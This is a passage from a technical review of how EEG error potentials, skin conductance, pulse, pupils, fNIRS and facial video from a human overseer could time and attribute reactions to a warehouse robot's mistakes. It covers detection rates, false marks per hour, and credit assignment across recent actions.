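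The 70.0% doesn't measure this accuracy, because the live score accepted a mark at any time after the error. When the decoder missed an error, the robot stood still until the trial ended at six seconds. Suppose the error came 1.3 s into the trial, as it did on average for able-bodied people in a later version of the experiment. That leaves 4.7 s in which a false mark could count as a success. If false marks were as common then as during correct movement, the chance of at least one would be

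$$1 - 0.868^{\,4.7/2.02} \approx 28\%$$

More than a quarter of missed reactions could have counted as hits by chance. Requiring the mark to come within 1.5 s of the error, as the researchers did when they tuned the thresholds, would cut this share to about 10%.

### The cost of not knowing when to look

*Feel Your Reach* (Müller-Putz, Kobler and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, in which 15 people steered a cursor towards one of four squares with a joystick and lost control of it in 30% of trials. In event-locked detection, where the decoder had the time of the error, it reached a true positive rate of 81.8% and a true negative rate of 96.4%. When it scanned the same kind of trial without that time, in a simulated live run, the rates fell to 64.5% and 84.0%.

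Much of the fall in the true negative rate could come from making more decisions per trial. An event-locked decoder makes one decision per trial, while a scanning decoder makes one at every step. Because neighbouring windows overlap, the number of effectively independent decisions is much smaller than the number of steps. If a trial contains four or five of them, each with a 3.6% chance of a false mark, the chance of at least one false mark is 14 to 17%. The observed figure was 16%. The decoder may therefore have judged each window about as accurately as before, but made more errors per trial because it had to judge several windows.

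Training a separate decoder for each person takes time, so the laboratory also tried one that needed no training data from its user. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020), in *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, trained a generic decoder on the 15 volunteers from 2019 and tested it on 16 new people. Eight of the new people had a spinal cord injury, but all eight could still move an arm well enough to steer the robot. Only the threshold was set for each person. It started at 0.7, and the researchers adjusted it after each of the first three blocks. A mark now had to come within 1.5 s of the error to count.

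| Group | True positive rate | True negative rate | Errors with a mark within 1.5 s, ignoring earlier false marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied | 56.4% | 77.9% | 71.1% |
| Spinal cord injury | 46.9% | 71.9% | 67.2% |

The gap between the first and last columns comes from trials in which the decoder marked the error promptly but had already produced a false mark a moment earlier. This happened in about 15% of the able-bodied group's error trials. Someone reading the record would find two marks within a few seconds and couldn't tell from the marks alone which was real.

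The generic decoder worked above chance for 11 of the 16 people, and all 11 had a clear ErrP. Three of the other five would also have stayed at chance with a decoder trained on their own data. The lower scores don't show that a generic decoder is worse, because the rules for a hit were stricter than in 2019 and the volunteers were older and more varied. In earlier tests by the same researchers, the two kinds of decoder performed similarly. Tuning the threshold still required known errors, though one block with nine of them took less than five minutes. The researchers note that nobody can easily check when an error occurred in real use, because it depends on what the user perceives.

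Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, tested asynchronous detection in a busier task. Ten people played a video game in which they steered a cursor around falling blocks. Every few seconds, the game turned the cursor's direction by 45, 90 or 180 degrees for two seconds. Each person's recording contained about an hour of EEG, with roughly 600 of these steering faults and 86 collisions with blocks.

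If the time of the error is known, a decoder can use voltages at fixed delays after it. For scanning EEG without marked events, Spüler and Niethammer got much better results from the strength of the slow rhythms between 1 and 12 Hz. That strength changes little when the window moves slightly, so a misplaced window affects the result less, but the exact start of the reaction should be harder to identify. The software also averaged its last three outputs, which spanned 125 ms.

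The area under the curve is the probability that the decoder gives a random window with an error a higher score than a random window without one. It was 0.692 for steering faults and 0.657 for collisions, where chance is 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, the decoder marked 44.2% of the seconds with a steering fault and left 75.1% of the fault-free seconds unmarked. At the same threshold, it marked only 8.7% of the seconds with a collision and left 96.1% of the others unmarked. Accuracy may have been low because the game gave people much more to do than the robot arm did.

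### Errors without a clear beginning

The experiments with the robot arm and the joystick used sudden errors that the software could time, but in the video game, players often saw a collision coming. The average brain response to a collision had a negative peak only 2 ms after it. That is far too early to be a reaction to the impact, so the peak must come from the player's earlier realisation that the block was unavoidable. An ErrP dates the person's realisation, which can come before or after the logged event.

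Gradual errors widen this gap. If a robot moving at 1 m/s veers 10 degrees off its planned path, it drifts another 17 cm from that path every second. An overseer who becomes concerned at 10 cm reacts about 0.6 s after the drift begins, and one who becomes concerned at 30 cm reacts after about 1.7 s. Even a perfect decoder would place their reactions more than a second apart. This resembles Zhu and colleagues' running-total model of late interventions. The drift could be dated to at least three moments: when the robot began to veer, when the error became visible, or when the overseer decided that something was wrong, which is the only one the mark can date.

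*Analysis and asynchronous detection of gradually unfolding errors during monitoring tasks* (Omedes, Iturrate and colleagues, 2015) compared sudden and gradual errors in a task where people watched a trajectory unfold. In the EEG of eight people, gradual errors produced no recognisable pattern on the scalp, and the researchers couldn't train a decoder on them, probably because they could align the trials only to the start of the deviation. If people notice a drift at different delays in different trials, their reactions largely cancel out in the average.

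However, a decoder trained on sudden errors could detect gradual ones when it scanned the signal. When the researchers re-examined the gradual errors it had detected, they found an ErrP-like pattern from brain areas that process errors. Some of this resemblance is built into the method, because stretches of EEG selected for looking like an ErrP will look like one on average, even if they are noise. The stronger evidence is that the decoder could detect gradual errors at all. For the warehouse, this suggests training a decoder on staged, sudden errors and then scanning for slower ones, though there would be no independent time to check its dates against.

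The delay can also change with the task. In *EEG Correlates of Error-Related Activity During Ballistic Computer Mouse Movements*, Amaunam, Sultana and colleagues asked people to move a mouse pointer to a target as fast as possible. In 34% of trials, the target jumped sideways just as the hand began to move. In the two people analysed so far, the EEG difference between error and correct trials peaked about 100 to 200 ms later than in most earlier work, and a simple classifier found only about half of the errors. The target's appearance also evoked large waves in correct trials, which could explain part of the delay. An overseer watching a fast robot might show a similar shift, and subtracting the lag measured in a slower task would then date her reactions 100 to 200 ms too late.

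Mattes and colleagues found that delays also vary from trial to trial within one task. A scanning decoder is fairly tolerant of this, because one of its windows will line up with the wave whether it arrives early or late. But the variation makes the date less accurate. If the overseer's brain responds to an error 150 ms later than usual, the decoder may still detect the reaction but will date it 150 ms too late.

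### EEG against the hand and foot

A button press has an exact time stamp, but the person may have decided to press it well before. In the driving-simulator experiment by Haufe and colleagues, where people responded at once, EEG reached a given accuracy sooner than the electrical activity of the leg muscles, which reached it sooner than the pedal. Combining the two bodily signals gained 130 ms, which would shorten the braking distance by 3.6 m at 100 km/h. That decoder looked for the intention to brake, which may show up sooner than an ErrP. A decoder like the one from 2019 would mark a visible error about 768 ms after it happened. The ten drivers mentioned earlier took 763 ms on average to brake, so the decoder would give no head start over a driver who reacts immediately.

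The warehouse overseer presses the stop button four seconds after the turn, so a well-aligned EEG mark would appear more than three seconds before the press. If the mark is genuine, it also narrows the period that must contain the cause from several seconds to about one.

Researchers can also use the overt response to teach a decoder about timing. Aimoldin, Mussabayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Latency as Weak Event-Time Supervision for EEG Reaction-Time Decoding*, treat a button press as an imprecise clue to an unseen event in the brain. Their data came from a task in which people pressed a button when one of two flickering patterns became dominant. For each two-second window of EEG $X$, the model estimates how likely it is that the relevant brain event happened at each time $t$. The probability of a press at time $y$ is then

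$$p(y \mid X) = \sum_t p(t \mid X)\,K(y \mid t)$$

where $K$ describes how widely presses scatter around the brain event. During training, the model adjusts $p(t \mid X)$ so that the observed presses become more probable. Nobody has to label the brain event itself.

The team trained the model on about 73,000 trials from 1,221 people and tested it on 292 others. After they adjusted $K$, intervals meant to contain 80% of the presses contained about 79% and were around 0.6 s wide. The best model's error was about 87% of the natural spread in reaction times. The gains the paper reports in milliseconds imply a typical error of roughly 300 ms. Always guessing the average reaction time would have given an error of about 340 ms, so the EEG added some, but limited, information. The new method's error was only about 6 ms lower than that of the best model that predicted a single number.

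A further test moved the two-second window earlier or later. A model that located the response should move its prediction within the window by the same amount. The predictions moved only about 54 to 67% as far, and training on shifted windows raised this to between 58 and 69%. Part of the accuracy therefore came from learning how long after the stimulus people usually press, which does not help date an overseer's reaction to an unscheduled mistake.

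This study concerns button presses in a visual task, so its intervals don't transfer directly to ErrPs. Aimoldin and colleagues mention error-related responses as a possible further use. Anyone who tried this would need to account for the overseer's habit of waiting before she presses stop. A model trained as if she reacted at the moment she pressed would learn to date her reactions several seconds late.

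### An hour of watching

Rare errors are a bigger problem for a scanning decoder than for an event-locked one, because the scanning decoder judges every moment and not only the robot's actions. The 2019 figures were a true positive rate of 70.0% and a false positive rate of 13.2% per trial. If an overseer watches the robot for an hour in which it makes 12 errors, one every five minutes, the hour divides into 1,800 two-second stretches, each about the length of a correct laboratory trial, and 1,788 of them contain no error.

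| | 100 laboratory trials | One hour of watching |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches with an error | 30 | 12 |
| Stretches without an error | 70 | 1,788 |
| Errors marked | 21 | 8.4 |
| Error-free stretches with a false mark | 9.2 | 236 |
| Share of marked stretches that are true | 69% | 3.4% |

The decoder is the same in both columns, but in the warehouse it would produce about 8 true marks and 236 false ones, or one false mark every 15 seconds.

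The calculation assumes that each error falls in its own stretch, that the laboratory rates hold for a whole hour, and that errors are sudden and easy to see. It also treats the stretches as independent, which affects how much the totals would vary from hour to hour but not the expected totals. Most of the other assumptions favor the decoder. The laboratory volunteers were steering the robot, and people tend to produce smaller ErrPs when they only watch. An overseer also walks, talks and looks around, which adds extra signals to the EEG.

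The results look worse when false marks are counted second by second. In the 2020 experiment, an average of 15% of the one-second intervals in the able-bodied group's correct trials contained a false mark, which would be about 540 an hour. The best person's rate was 2.3%, or about 83 an hour. Even if the decoder caught all 12 errors for that person, only about 13% of its marks would be true. Spüler and Niethammer's figures for steering faults are worse. If each error lasted one second, their decoder would mark about 5 of the 12 and almost 900 error-free seconds.

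The table below shows what a stricter threshold would do over the same hour. It assumes the decoder's scores follow two normal curves with the same spread, one for errors and one for everything else, placed to reproduce the 70.0% and 86.8%.

| False positive rate per stretch | Errors marked, out of 12 | False marks per hour | Share of marks that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2% | 8.4 | 236 | 3% |
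| 5% | 6.0 | 89 | 6% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 18 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 33% |

At the 1% setting, an engineer would check about 21 moments on video for each hour and find three of the twelve errors. For half of the marks to be true, the threshold would have to be so high that the decoder caught only about 3% of errors, or one every three hours. The figures for strict thresholds are probably too optimistic, because a loose electrode or a clenched jaw can produce much more extreme scores than a normal curve predicts.

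The robot's log could reduce the number of stretches that the decoder has to examine. Suppose the robot makes 60 turns an hour, and all 12 errors are wrong turns. If the software ignored every mark that didn't follow a turn, and the detection rates stayed the same, it would keep about 8 true marks and 6 false ones. But an error that doesn't begin with a turn, such as a carton slipping off the robot's back, would never appear in the record.

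## What do skin conductance, pulse, pupils, blood oxygen and facial movement add?

Skin conductance, pulse and blood oxygen change over seconds, so they can't show when a reaction happened as precisely as EEG can. Pupils and faces react faster, but to many things besides errors. They might still help confirm an EEG mark, which would be useful because a decoder scanning continuous EEG can produce a false mark every 15 seconds.

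### The course of a skin conductance response

Researchers measure skin conductance by applying a small constant voltage between two electrodes on the skin and recording the current. The skin conductance level drifts over minutes, usually between 2 and 20 microsiemens (µS), and brief responses rise above it, often by 0.1 to 1 µS. *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses* used the level to track sustained arousal and the brief responses to track reactions to individual startling stimuli. An overseer's alarm at a wrong turn would appear in the brief responses, if at all.

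*Publication recommendations for electrodermal measurements*, written by Boucsein, Fowles and colleagues for the Society for Psychophysiological Research, sets out how to record and report skin conductance. In typical textbook values, skin conductance starts to rise one to three seconds after an event, peaks one to three seconds later, and then takes two to ten seconds to fall halfway back. The initial delay is mostly physical, because the nerve fibres that drive the sweat glands conduct at only about a metre per second and the sweat then has to rise through its ducts.

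Researchers allow for some variation in the delay before a response begins. In *Emotion, attention and stress regulation as markers of resilience*, a study of Israeli soldiers, a response counted as a reaction to a startling stimulus if it began one to four seconds afterwards. If the same window holds for the warehouse overseer, a response that begins at noon was caused by something between 11:59:56 and 11:59:59. Subtracting the middle value of 2.5 s would leave an error of up to 1.5 s either way, in which time a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 1.5 m. The overseer presses the stop button four seconds after the turn towards aisle 6, so her response to the turn would probably begin before the press, but possibly only just before.

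### Separating responses that overlap

A response takes several seconds to fade, so a second one often starts before the first is over. Analysts describe the recording as a series of bursts of activity in the nerves that drive the sweat glands (sudomotor bursts). Each burst produces a response of the same shape:

$$y(t) = L(t) + \sum_k a_k\,h(t - t_k) + \varepsilon(t), \qquad h(t) = e^{-t/\tau_1} - e^{-t/\tau_2}$$

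Here $y$ is the measured conductance, $L$ is the slowly drifting level, $a_k$ and $t_k$ are the size and time of burst $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The shape $h$ rises quickly and decays slowly. Common values for its two constants are $\tau_1 = 2$ s and $\tau_2 = 0.75$ s, which put the peak 1.2 s after the burst.

Two equal bursts less than 1.2 s apart produce a single peak, because the first response is still rising when the second begins. If the robot turns the wrong way and a carton slips half a second later, the trace shows one slightly larger peak.

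Deconvolution works backwards from the trace to the bursts. For this particular shape, the calculation needs only the conductance above the drifting level, $x = y - L$, and its first two rates of change:

$$d(t) = \frac{x + (\tau_1 + \tau_2)\,x' + \tau_1\tau_2\,x''}{\tau_1 - \tau_2}$$

During the passive decay after a burst, the terms cancel and $d$ is zero. A new burst makes the conductance bend upwards, and $d$ jumps at that moment even if the trace has no separate peak. In principle, this separates the reaction to the turn from the reaction to the slip.

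Noise makes $d$ hard to estimate because differentiating a signal twice magnifies its small fluctuations. If the device takes ten readings a second, each with a random error of 0.01 µS, the noise in $d$ is about as large as the burst behind a genuine 0.1 µS response. Software therefore smooths $d$, which blurs nearby bursts together again. The shape of the response also differs between people. If someone's conductance decays more slowly than the software assumes, the software fits the long tail by adding bursts that never happened. Even a perfect deconvolution gives only the time of the burst at the sweat gland, which comes a second or more after the overseer's reaction.

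The study of soldiers used a program of this kind, Ledalab, and ignored responses below 0.05 µS, while the study of freezing used a minimum of 0.01 µS. Such choices affect how many reactions a record contains, and there is no agreed method. Ney, Pardo and Lipp (2024) report in *EzySCR* that scoring methods vary widely and that most researchers still trust manual inspection over most fully automated scoring. Inspecting eight hours of overseer data by hand would be very slow.

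### Responses without errors, and errors without responses

Skin conductance responses also occur without any particular trigger, typically one to three times a minute in a person at rest. At two a minute, an hour of watching would include about 120 responses not caused by anything in the scene, ten times the number of errors in the warehouse example.

Using the robot's log would help here as it did for EEG. If the software looked only at the window from one to four seconds after each turn, a spontaneous response would begin in that window about 10% of the time. With 60 turns an hour, 12 of them wrong, about five of the 48 correct turns would get a false mark, similar to the six estimated for EEG under the same restriction. But an overseer who walks and talks will have more spontaneous responses than someone sitting still. At ten a minute, the chance of a false mark rises to 39% per turn.

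Some errors will produce no skin conductance response. Perhaps 5 to 10% of healthy people barely show these responses, so an engineer would have to test each overseer before relying on the signal. Responses also habituate, and repeating a simple stimulus such as a tone usually eliminates them within two to eight presentations. A robot's mistakes vary more than a tone and matter more to the person watching, so responses to them may take longer to fade, but an overseer who has seen 50 harmless wrong turns may well have stopped responding to them.

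Movement causes errors in skin conductance readings because pressing on an electrode or bending a finger changes the contact. Sweating also regulates body temperature, so a warm loading bay raises skin conductance, while cold hands respond weakly and late. A deep breath or a cough can produce a response that looks just like one caused by alarm.

The hardest problem for a learning agent is that it can't tell from arousal alone whether an overseer approves or disapproves. Her palms may sweat when a robot nearly hits a shelf, and also when it slips through a gap she thought was too narrow. An agent that treated every response as disapproval would also learn to avoid the successful manoeuvre.

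There is good evidence that people's own mistakes affect these signals. In *To err is autonomic*, Hajcak, McDonald and Simons recorded heart rate and skin conductance alongside the EEG. Errors produced skin conductance responses and slowed the heart for several seconds. The skin response was related to how much people slowed down on the next trial, but the change in heart rate was not. *Error-related psychophysiology and negative affect* (Hajcak, McDonald and Simons, 2004) describes both measures as sensitive to the internal detection of errors.

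These are averages over many errors that the volunteers made themselves, so they don't show how often a single reaction could be detected in someone watching a robot. The learning experiments described below used pulse, blood oxygen or faces, so they don't provide a detection rate for skin conductance either.

### Pulse as a reward

The heart slows briefly after a mistake or an unexpected event but speeds up under threat. Software that looks only for a faster heartbeat could therefore miss the reaction of an overseer who notices a mistake but doesn't feel threatened. A resting heart beats about once a second, so the intervals between beats can't time a reaction more precisely than that, and a change that unfolds over several beats takes longer to recognise.

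The pulse wave in a finger also shrinks when someone is startled or anxious, because the body diverts blood from the fingers. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used this to train a simulated car. Four experienced drivers each steered through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with an optical sensor on one finger. In one recording, the pulse wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall, so the signal can come before the event that an ordinary log would record.

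The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view through the windscreen. The car never needed a person again after that. As it learned, the network looked at each camera image and produced the pulse it would expect in a human driver, and the car's reward became

$$\hat r = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)\tilde r$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, such as speed or distance covered, and $\tilde r$ is the predicted pulse size. A calm pulse gives more reward. The balance between the two mattered a great deal. When $\lambda$ was low, the car avoided collisions partly by hardly moving. At a middle value of about 0.25, it learned faster than with the task reward alone and went longer without crashing. It also did better than a car whose extra reward was simply its distance from the nearest wall.

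It is unclear how much of this came from the drivers' bodies. The networks' typical prediction errors were between 0.10 and 0.19, and McDuff and Kapoor compared them with random guesses, which is a weak test. If those guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reported figures imply that always answering 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18 for the first driver, whose network had an error of 0.189. That network was used for the main learning results, though the other three drivers' networks performed similarly in training the car. The networks may have learned that tight corners are bad without predicting anyone's pulse well.

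The design would also fail when the overseer reacts to something the camera doesn't show. The entrance to aisle 6 looks the same on camera whether the aisle is open or closed, so a network given only the image would predict the same pulse in both cases. To benefit from what the overseer heard on the radio, the agent would need her actual pulse at that moment. Also, the volunteers in this experiment were driving, which is probably more stressful than watching a carton robot take a wrong turn.

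### Pupils

Pupils respond sooner than the skin does, typically starting to widen within about half a second of a surprising event and peaking a second or two after it. Many laboratory studies have found that they widen after people's own errors, but they also widen after rare events of any kind, because these draw attention. A robot that took an unusual but sensible route could therefore produce the same widening as one that took a wrong turn.

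Bright loading doors are a bigger problem, because the pupil reacts to a change in brightness within about a fifth of a second, and usually much more strongly than it reacts to surprise. Software could try to subtract the expected effect of the light, but it would need to know how bright the scene was wherever the overseer looked.

### Blood oxygen

The fNIRS headband measures an even slower response. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, put its delay at five to seven seconds. They recorded from the front of the brain in 25 people who watched or steered a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander or the bird in Flappy Bird. When people only watched, the agent acted well at first, then switched to bad behaviour until the attempt ended. When the robot arm behaved badly, it either moved smoothly to the wrong place or jerked about and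 sometimes dropped the block.

The researchers cut the signal into windows of five to seven seconds and trained classifiers to tell good behaviour from bad. They scored the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of positive predictions that are correct. For people watching the robot arm, the F1 was 0.72 with two classes and 0.50 with three, where chance was 0.50 and 0.33. Classifiers fitted to a single person reached 0.79 and 0.75 on average, but none of them worked on anyone else.

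The two-class score for the watched robot arm fell to 0.54 when the classifier was tested on a person whose data it hadn't been trained on, and the average over all six conditions was 0.49, about chance level. Extra training on a fifth of the new person's data raised the average to 0.55. The headband would therefore need calibration for each overseer, and a short calibration helped only a little.

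The within-person scores may also be too high. Windows that last five to seven seconds and start every one or two seconds share most of their signal. Unless the researchers kept neighbouring windows together when splitting the data, the classifier would have trained on near copies of the windows it was tested on.

These classifiers could hardly have recognised a reaction to a single action, because each window took its label from the agent's behaviour at the window's end, and the blood response to that behaviour peaks five to seven seconds later. The method could work because the bad behaviour went on for so long. It would be much harder to detect a reaction to a robot that turns the wrong way and corrects itself a second later.

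In a follow-up, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube and place it on a target. The robot learned offline from recorded actions, each paired with the brain signal that accompanied it. The decoder classified the signal as a response to good or bad behaviour, and the software used the result to adjust a number $x$ in the learning algorithm:

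$$n = \beta\,(x + c\,\mu[\hat y])$$

In this formula, $\hat y$ is the class that the decoder chose, $c$ is its confidence, $\mu[\hat y]$ is the value of $x$ that the researchers expected for behaviour of that class, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. They tried three choices of $x$:

| What the brain signal adjusted | What this number does | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value | Estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation | Clear improvement |
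| Replay priority | Decides which past experiences the robot revisits most often | Modest improvement |
| Reward | Scores the immediate result of the action | Little or none |

The comparison is fair because the baseline robot learned from the same recorded actions without the brain signal. The researchers also corrupted the decoder's output at random, and the improvement from adjusting the Q-value shrank as the corruption increased, which suggests the gain depended on that output. The signal helped most when the robot received the data at the very start of its training. Once the robot succeeded in more than a fifth of its attempts, the signal no longer made a difference.

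However, the decoder had trained on recordings from the same group of people, and the earlier results suggest it would be close to guessing for anyone new. The labels also came from comparing the robot's actions with a near-optimal policy, which assumes that the person watching would agree with that policy. Santaniello and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is serious when there is a hidden cue. If the policy relied on an outdated map, the turn towards aisle 6 would be labelled as correct, and a decoder trained on that label would learn to read the overseer's alarm as approval.

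### Faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded the faces of people watching an agent perform a task badly, and trained a neural network to relate their facial reactions to measures such as the agent's reward. The network could rank events in the task by how good they were. They also used live reactions to improve the agent's policy, and used the trained network to evaluate a robot arm's movements in a new task. So facial reactions can carry enough information to teach an agent something, at least when people are watching closely and the events are clear.

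Results are much weaker on larger and messier video collections. Public competitions now let teams test their methods on the same recordings. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) asked teams to detect failures from facial expression, speech and body language in conversations between people and a robot that coached them on well-being. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) used conversations with a robot or voice assistant. Nine teams registered and two submitted models, both of which beat the organisers' baseline.

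The 2026 edition of the ERR@HRI challenge comes closest to the overseer's situation, because the people filmed only watched. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) gave teams webcam video from the Bystander Affect Detection dataset, of 45 people watching 40 clips of failures by robots or people and six clips without a failure. The teams had to tell from a person's face whether the clip showed a failure. The organisers' neural network had a balanced accuracy of 0.504, about chance level, on people it hadn't trained on.

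The other scores imply that the network marked about 259 of the 283 failure clips correctly but recognised only about 4 of the 43 clips without a failure. Its accuracy would then be about 81%, while answering "failure" every time would have scored 87%. On average, the network produced its first correct mark after 9% of a clip, or little more than a second, but this is not evidence of a fast reaction because it answered "failure" nearly all the time.

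In a separate task, 29 people watched clips that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well. The correct answer was each person's own prediction, which makes it a better model of an overseer than labels taken from the event. The baseline's area under the curve was 0.564, slightly above chance. Anticipation evidently shows in the face, but only faintly in two-second clips. Three teams submitted valid models in 2026, and each beat the baseline on at least one task.

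People also partly control their facial expressions and use them to communicate. An overseer may grimace at a robot's mistake because a colleague is standing next to her, when she would have ignored it alone, or smile at a near miss out of embarrassment. Software that reads her face also has to handle talking, poor lighting and her turning away from the camera.

### Combining signals

Santaniello and colleagues suggest using fNIRS and EEG together because each measures something the other doesn't, but they haven't tested the combination. The clearest measured benefit of combining signals comes from the driving simulator, where EEG and leg-muscle activity together showed braking 130 ms earlier than the brake pedal did. That figure compares the pair with the pedal, so it doesn't show how much either signal added to the other.

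A rough calculation suggests that skin conductance could help filter out EEG's false marks. In the hour of watching described earlier, scanning EEG produced about 8 true marks and 236 false ones. Suppose the software kept an EEG mark only if a skin conductance response began one to four seconds after the marked moment. At two spontaneous responses a minute, about 10% of the false marks, or roughly 22, would survive by chance. If half of the real reactions also produced a skin conductance response, 4 true marks would remain. The share of marks that are true would rise from 3% to about 16%, and the timing would still be as precise as EEG's.

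That estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that false EEG marks and spontaneous skin responses occur independently. If the overseer coughs, clenches her jaw or grabs a falling box, she may disturb the EEG and then sweat a few seconds later. The figure of half of the real reactions is also a guess, and the share could easily be far lower for mild errors late in a shift.

The delays and timing errors below are approximate. Those for pulse, pupils and faces have the least direct support from experiments with robots.

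| Signal | Delay after the event | Error in dating a reaction | Main confounds | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related potential (EEG) | Wave at 0.2–0.5 s; mark at about 0.8 s | Several hundred milliseconds | Eye and muscle activity, workload, boredom | Cap with 8–64 electrodes, usually with gel |
| Skin conductance | Onset at 1–4 s | Up to 1.5 s either way | Any arousal, movement, temperature, deep breaths | Two electrodes on the fingers or palm |
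| Pulse | One beat to several seconds | At least a second | Posture, exertion, general stress | Finger sensor, wristband or chest electrodes |
| Pupil width | Onset at about 0.5 s, peak at 1–2 s | Probably about a second | Light, any rare event, mental effort | Eye-tracking camera or glasses |
| Blood oxygen (fNIRS) | 5–7 s | Several seconds | Movement, differences between people, slow drift | Headband with light sources and detectors |
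| Facial movement | Roughly 0.5 s to a few seconds; can precede the failure | Varies widely between people | Talking, politeness, lighting, a turned head | Video camera |

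## Can the record show which action or object the overseer reacted to?

The record can show this only roughly. The time of a recorded reaction narrows the cause to a few of the robot's recent actions, and an eye tracker can show which object the overseer was looking at. When a robot moves continuously, or several things happen at once, neither method is precise enough to identify the cause of a single reaction with much confidence.

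Localizing a reaction can mean tying it to one step in the robot's behaviour or to one thing in the scene. To correct the behaviour, an engineer needs to know the step, such as the turn towards aisle 6 rather than the braking just before it. To find out what caught the overseer's attention, the engineer needs to know the thing, such as this robot rather than the one beside it.

EEG recordings contain spatial information only about the head. In Spüler and Niethammer's video game, the responses to steering faults and to collisions were both strongest around the electrodes FCz and Cz, near the crown, in all ten players. The overseer's response would probably be strongest there too, whether the robot that made the error was on her left or her right. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe EEG as good at timing and poor at location.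 A sharper image of the brain still would not show which robot she reacted to, because people produce error potentials whether they see, hear or feel the error, as Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) note in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*.

### Sharing credit among recent actions

Researchers usually link a late signal to an agent's actions by dividing it among the steps that could have caused it. Knox and Stone (2009) worked this out for button presses in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. In their framework, TAMER, a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval, and the agent learns to predict which actions will earn approval. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so people could easily judge each placement. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks between two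 hills to gain speed, the agent acted about every 150 ms, so it had already acted again by the time anyone pressed a key.

Knox and Stone gave each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the press was a response to it. Number the actions backwards from the press, so that action $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before it and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, with $t_0 = 0$. The credit for action $i$ is

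$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the delay between an action and the press it provokes. They set $f$ to zero for the first 0.2 s, because published reaction times suggested that nobody responds faster than that. For Mountain Car, they made $f$ flat between 0.2 and 0.6 s. That window is 400 ms long, so each press spread its credit over three or four actions, and no action got more than 37.5%.

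Every press therefore puts some undeserved blame on the actions next to the one the overseer disliked. This matters little if those neighbouring actions vary, because only the disliked action is there every time. But if a robot always brakes before it turns, braking will get a share of the blame for every wrong turn, and more presses won't correct that. The blurring evidently didn't prevent learning in Mountain Car. Nineteen people trained the car, and on average across 20 attempts it did better than two versions of a standard learning algorithm that had no human trainer.

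The same formula would work for EEG if $f$ described the delay between an action and its mark. Suppose the warehouse robot's software issues a motor command every 200 ms, and the overseer reacts to one of them. After the engineer subtracts the decoder's average lag, the mark falls in the middle of that command. If the remaining timing error is normally distributed, the credit depends on its standard deviation, as in these illustrative cases:

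| Standard deviation of the timing error | Right command | Each neighbour | Each command two away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 38% | 24% | 6% |
| 500 ms | 16% | 15% | 12% |
| 1 s | 8% | 8% | 7% |

If the reaction dates from the middle of a command, the second column is also the chance that the engineer would be right to blame the command the corrected mark falls on. EEG marks have a timing error of several hundred milliseconds, so the 500 ms row is probably the most realistic. That row divides the credit almost evenly among three commands. A skin conductance response that could begin anywhere from one to four seconds after its cause would spread its credit over 15 commands, at about 7% each.

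Unlike a button press, a mark may have no cause in the scene. Knox and Stone could assume that each press was aimed at something, but only about 3.4% of the marks in the estimated hour of continuous scanning were real. Even with the 200 ms spread, the chance that a given mark was a reaction to the command with the most credit would be 38% of 3.4%, or about 1.3%. An engineer should therefore multiply each command's share of the credit by the probability that the mark is real.

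The formula also assigns credit only to past actions. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, argue that people respond to what they expect an agent to do as well as to what it has done. They give the example of an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake. They also cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 15 of 18 people rewarded an agent for empty bowls or trays that it had never touched. Similarly, the overseer may react when the robot slows down at the junction because she can see that it is about to turn. The formula would then assign the blame to the slowing down, and the robot might learn to take junctions faster. Knox and colleagues saw no obvious rule for dividing credit between past and future actions.

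Some EEG studies avoid the credit assignment problem by aligning the signals in advance. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot arm with recorded EEG from people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. The decoder received EEG segments already aligned in time, and its output became the reward for a step. In a live session with a continuously moving arm, someone would still have to decide which step each segment belonged to.

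### One action at a time

Most laboratory tasks avoid the problem by making the agent act slowly. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, five people silently watched an agent play three simple grid games at one move every 1.5 s. The software sent each action to the EEG recorder, which time-stamped it. Most of the response to one move is over before the next, so there is little doubt about which move caused it. Even a scanning decoder with a timing error of 500 ms would assign about 87% of the credit to the right move if the mark fell in the middle of that move's 1.5 s slot.

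Spüler and Niethammer's game ran continuously, but they spaced its steering faults 5 to 8 s apart. After a collision, the game ran for another second before stopping, so that the players' response to the stop wouldn't mix with their response to the collision.

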